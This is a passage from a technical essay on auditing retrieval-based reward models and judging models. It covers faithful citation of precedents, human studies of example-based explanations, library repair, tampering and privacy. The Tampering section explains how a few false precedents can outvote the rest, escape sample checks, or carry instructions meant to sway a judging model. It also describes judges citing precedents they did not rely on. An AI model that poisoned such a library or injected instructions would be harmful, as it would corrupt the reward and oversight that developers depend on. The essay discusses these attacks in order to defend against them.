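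So the lead is a sum over precedents of a kind, but over all of them. With 50,000 comparisons, an auditor faces 50,000 mostly tiny terms instead of 16 votes. Deleting a comparison also changes the p of every other one, so its term in the sum isn't the effect of removing it. Influence functions estimate that effect without retraining:

change in the lead ≈ −(1 − pᵢ) × dᵢᵀ H⁻¹ (z_A − z_B)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a linear head on frozen embeddings, this is quick to compute, and the developer can check it by retraining. If training also adjusted the language model, H has billions of rows and columns, so the developer has to approximate it crudely, and retraining to check one example is expensive. Retrieval's advantage is therefore large over a fully fine-tuned reward model but more modest over a linear head.

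### Whether a judging model used its precedents

When a judging model reads the precedents and cites one, the cited case may not have affected the verdict. Citations in retrieval-augmented generation have the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model can instead answer from what it already knows and then look for a document that supports the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such a citation can be correct and still give a misleading impression of credibility.

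Few developers seem to measure how many citations are faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines three search agents whose original papers reported answer quality but not citation faithfulness.

An auditor can test a precedent by changing it and rerunning the judge. Suppose the judge approves an answer with a probability of 0.90 and cites an earlier approval.

1. **Remove the precedent.** If the probability stays at 0.89, the judge didn't need it. If it falls to 0.60, the precedent mattered.
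2. **Reverse its label**, and rewrite the stored reason to match. A large drop means that the judge follows what people decided.
3. **Swap it for an irrelevant case with the same label.** If the probability fell in the second test but stays at 0.90 here, the judge is probably copying labels whether or not the cases are relevant.

Judging models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should first run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the probability varies. Removing a case also shortens the prompt and moves the other cases, so removing an unrelated case is a useful control. If five precedents all support the same verdict, removing one may change nothing even though the five together determined the verdict. Testing every combination of eight precedents takes 256 runs, which is practical for a serious dispute but not for routine checks.

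Hong and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels, described earlier, was a bulk version of the second test. It showed that precedents can strongly influence a judge trained with them, but it did not show which precedent influenced a particular verdict.

A verdict can be right even if the cited precedent had no effect on it. But the overseer should know when this happens, because correcting that precedent won't change the verdict. The simplest way to tell them is to run the removal test automatically and show the result next to the citation.

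### Whether examples help people catch errors

Even a faithful precedent is useful only if it helps people notice mistakes. Most experiments that test this use image classifiers, and the results are mixed.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people a classifier's readings of handwritten digits. One group also saw the three most similar training images, and the other saw three unrelated ones. People rated how correct each reading was on a scale of 1 to 5. Similar images made wrong readings look slightly more correct, with average ratings of 1.82 against 1.62 in one experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in another. Similar images had no effect on ratings of correct readings. The harm was small and people still recognised most of the errors, though digits are easy to read.

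Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested a harder task with a total of 709 people in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. One of their classifiers used a real nearest-neighbour vote among 20 training images, so the examples were faithful to how it decided. On bird photos, people who saw its neighbours caught 33% of its errors, while people who saw only an ordinary classifier's verdict caught 41% of that classifier's errors. The groups saw different photos and different errors, so the gap may not be entirely due to the examples.

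The display may have contributed to the problem. It showed up to five neighbours, all from the species the classifier had chosen, so a close vote could look unanimous apart from the confidence figure. A third classifier compared small parts of the images and drew boxes around the matching parts. People caught 53% of its errors but also rejected slightly more of its correct verdicts. For text, highlighting the passages that make two cases similar might help in the same way.

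The same study also compared the nearest-neighbour vote with the trained classifier on novel inputs, using the same encoder for both. The vote was 1.4 points less accurate on ordinary photos, equally accurate on one set of unusual images, and 0.6 to 4.3 points more accurate on three others. This slightly favours retrieval, though the result concerns accuracy and not calibration.

#### Similar to a model, or similar to a person

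An embedding that works well for classification can still retrieve examples that confuse people. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell butterflies from moths. With each photo, people saw one labelled butterfly and one labelled moth, but no AI verdict.

| How the system chose the examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal) |
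|---|---|---|
| Nearest, by a classifier's embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, by an embedding also trained on people's judgments of similarity | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The classifier was about 97% accurate on both tasks, yet its nearest examples were worse than random ones for butterflies and no better for X-rays. Adding about 4,000 human judgments of which of two photos looked more like a third made the butterfly examples far more useful. A developer could collect similar judgments about prompts and answers. The scorer should then use the same embedding that selects the examples, because examples chosen by a different one would be persuasive without being the basis for the score.

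Liu and colleagues also showed that the choice of examples can easily steer people. They showed people the nearest example from the class the classifier had predicted and the farthest from the other class. When they measured distance with the classifier's embedding, people's accuracy on butterflies and moths rose from 60.5% to 79.5%, because the classifier was usually right. If the verdict were wrong, the same selection method would push people towards the mistake. An audit screen should therefore show both the nearest approvals and the nearest rejections.

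#### Showing the judge's record

The most encouraging study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), had only 26 participants. They predicted either whether someone earned over $50,000 or what someone's profession was. For each case, they saw the AI's prediction and the two most similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. They were about 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with about 60% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the AI on the same cases.

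People improved by following the AI when it was right, not by catching its errors. The AI was wrong in 78 of the decisions people made with examples. People had answered 38 of those correctly on their own, and 34 after seeing the AI's prediction and the examples. No group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the examples added.

But people did catch errors when the examples showed that the AI had made mistakes on similar cases. Among those 78 decisions, they were right 20 times out of 23 when the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and 9 times out of 33 when it had been right about both. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its new prediction was correct. This suggests that a reward model could usefully show, for each precedent, people's verdict beside the verdict the judge would have given with that precedent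 removed from the library.

Typical examples may also work better than the nearest ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people on digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script chosen to be unfamiliar. People judged the classifier's verdicts correctly 70% of the time when they saw typical members of the predicted class, and 65% with the nearest neighbours. If the classifier wrongly labels an image "4", typical 4s make the error obvious, whereas the nearest neighbours may be odd-looking 4s. The study had no comparison group without examples. The typical examples didn't produce the verdict, so an audit screen should label them as illustrations.

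Examples may also change how people see the case. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found that neighbouring examples helped people predict whether a classifier would be right, but also found signs that the examples influenced how people classified the image themselves. Asking auditors for their own verdict before showing them the precedents would reduce this risk.

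Developers should test their own audit screens, because auditors can feel they understand a verdict and still misjudge it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in one of its experiments, adding an explanation to an AI prediction raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. It recommends measuring responses to right and wrong outputs separately. If a judge is right 80% of the time, an auditor who approves everything is also right 80% of the time but catches no mistakes. Developers can add verdicts already known to be right or wrong to the review queue, then count how many wrong ones auditors catch and how many right ones they overturn.

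### Repairing the library

Once an auditor confirms that a precedent is wrong, the developer has to correct it and find the earlier verdicts it affected. Finding those verdicts requires a log that records, for each verdict, the versions of the library and the encoder, and the neighbours' identifiers, weights and labels at the time. A case that is obsolete because it reflects an old rule should be marked inactive rather than deleted, so that auditors can still reconstruct the verdicts it influenced.

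The log makes affected verdicts quick to find. In a library the size of CaseLaw's, a typical case votes in about 400 of every million verdicts. Recounting those 400 takes almost no time, and only verdicts with close votes will change. A hub that votes 100 times as often would affect 40,000.

A new case can also change the verdicts on past inputs, even though it appears in none of the old logs. The developer can find the affected inputs by searching for those that are closer to the new case than to their own 16th neighbour. If the system uses a judging model, the developer has to rerun it on each of these inputs.

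Correcting a bad precedent in the library stops the reward model from rewarding the answers that precedent favored, but it doesn't undo any training a language model has already done against the faulty scores. That model may already have learned to write those answers.

Besides rescoring the calibration cases after an edit, the developer may need to have people relabel them, because changing a rule can make the old labels wrong. The developer should also keep the calibration cases separate from the test cases used to find bad precedents. If someone edits the library until it does well on a set of cases, the errors on that set will be smaller than the errors on new cases, and intervals based on them will be too narrow.

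New cases need checking before they enter the library. In the procedure Lu and colleagues describe for CaseLaw, new posts first go into a separate, unsearched log. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch qualifies for the library if at least 95% of the sampled labels match their own. The labels in the log appear to be the system's own verdicts, so admitting a batch can turn unchecked verdicts into precedents. A batch with five errors in a sample of 100 would pass, but by the exact bound used earlier, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Admitting only the cases that a person has checked would be safer.

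### Tampering

Anyone who can add false cases to an editable library can also corrupt its verdicts. If 16 neighbours vote, nine wrongly approved cases placed close to a particular kind of request can outvote the other seven. Nine cases are about 0.02% of a library of 40,000, so overall accuracy would hardly change and a general benchmark would probably miss the corruption. An attacker would have to corrupt far more of a reward head's training data to be as sure of the result, because the head learns from all its data at once.

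Checking a sample is a weak defence against such a small attack. If nine of 1,000 submitted cases are false and moderators check 100 at random, they have a 39% chance of seeing none of the nine. If they see one, agreement is still 99%, above a 95% standard.

A developer who records where each case came from can suspend everything else from a source after finding one false case. Limiting each source's votes also makes an attack harder. If no source can have more than two of the 16 votes, an attacker needs five sources to get a majority of nine. The limit has to apply to verified people or organisations, since anyone can open five accounts.

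Developers can also keep a fixed set of test cases on sensitive subjects and compare the verdicts before and after every update. If an update meant to add cooking questions changes a verdict about medicines, someone should investigate before it goes live. A judging model reads the stored text, so a false case could contain instructions written to influence the model, and reviewers should look for these before admitting a case.

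### Privacy

A useful precedent is often a real conversation, which may include names, health problems or legal trouble. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measured how much private text an attacker could extract from nearest-neighbour language models. The private data were emails from the energy company Enron, and the language model was GPT-2, a small early model. The table shows how many email addresses, phone numbers and web links the attack recovered, along with each system's perplexity (lower is better).

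| System | Identifiers recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, no private data | 0 | 30.28 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 28 | 20.63 |
| Public model with the emails as stored examples | 35 | 18.41 |
| Fine-tuned model with the emails as stored examples | 54 | 16.12 |
| The same, after replacing identifiers with dummy text in the store and the training data | 0 | 16.51 |

Storing the emails leaked somewhat more identifiers than training on them, and doing both leaked the most. Replacing the identifiers stopped this kind of leak and made the predictions only slightly worse. Attempts to recover whole passages were much harder to block, because private information doesn't always have a recognisable form, as a phone number does.

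A reward model outputs a score instead of text, so its normal output should leak less. But if it also reports the distance to the nearest precedent, it can reveal whether a particular text is in the library, since an exact copy has a distance of zero. Publishing a case's Shapley value is also risky because, as *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) explains, the value depends on all the other cases and can reveal something about them.

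The audit itself is the larger privacy risk, because an auditor who is shown a precedent reads another person's conversation. Developers can remove names and contact details before storing a case, but they have to keep the facts that decided it. A child's age, for example, may be both private and the reason for the verdict. Developers could then store an age range or let only a few reviewers read the full text.

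Retrieval makes it easier to honour a request for deletion. The developer can remove the record and its embedding immediately, whereas a trained head would need retraining to remove a person's influence from its weights. But old versions of the library and logs of past verdicts may still contain the text. The developer can erase the text and embedding from those too, and keep only the record's identifier, label and voting weight, which are enough to recompute an old vote.
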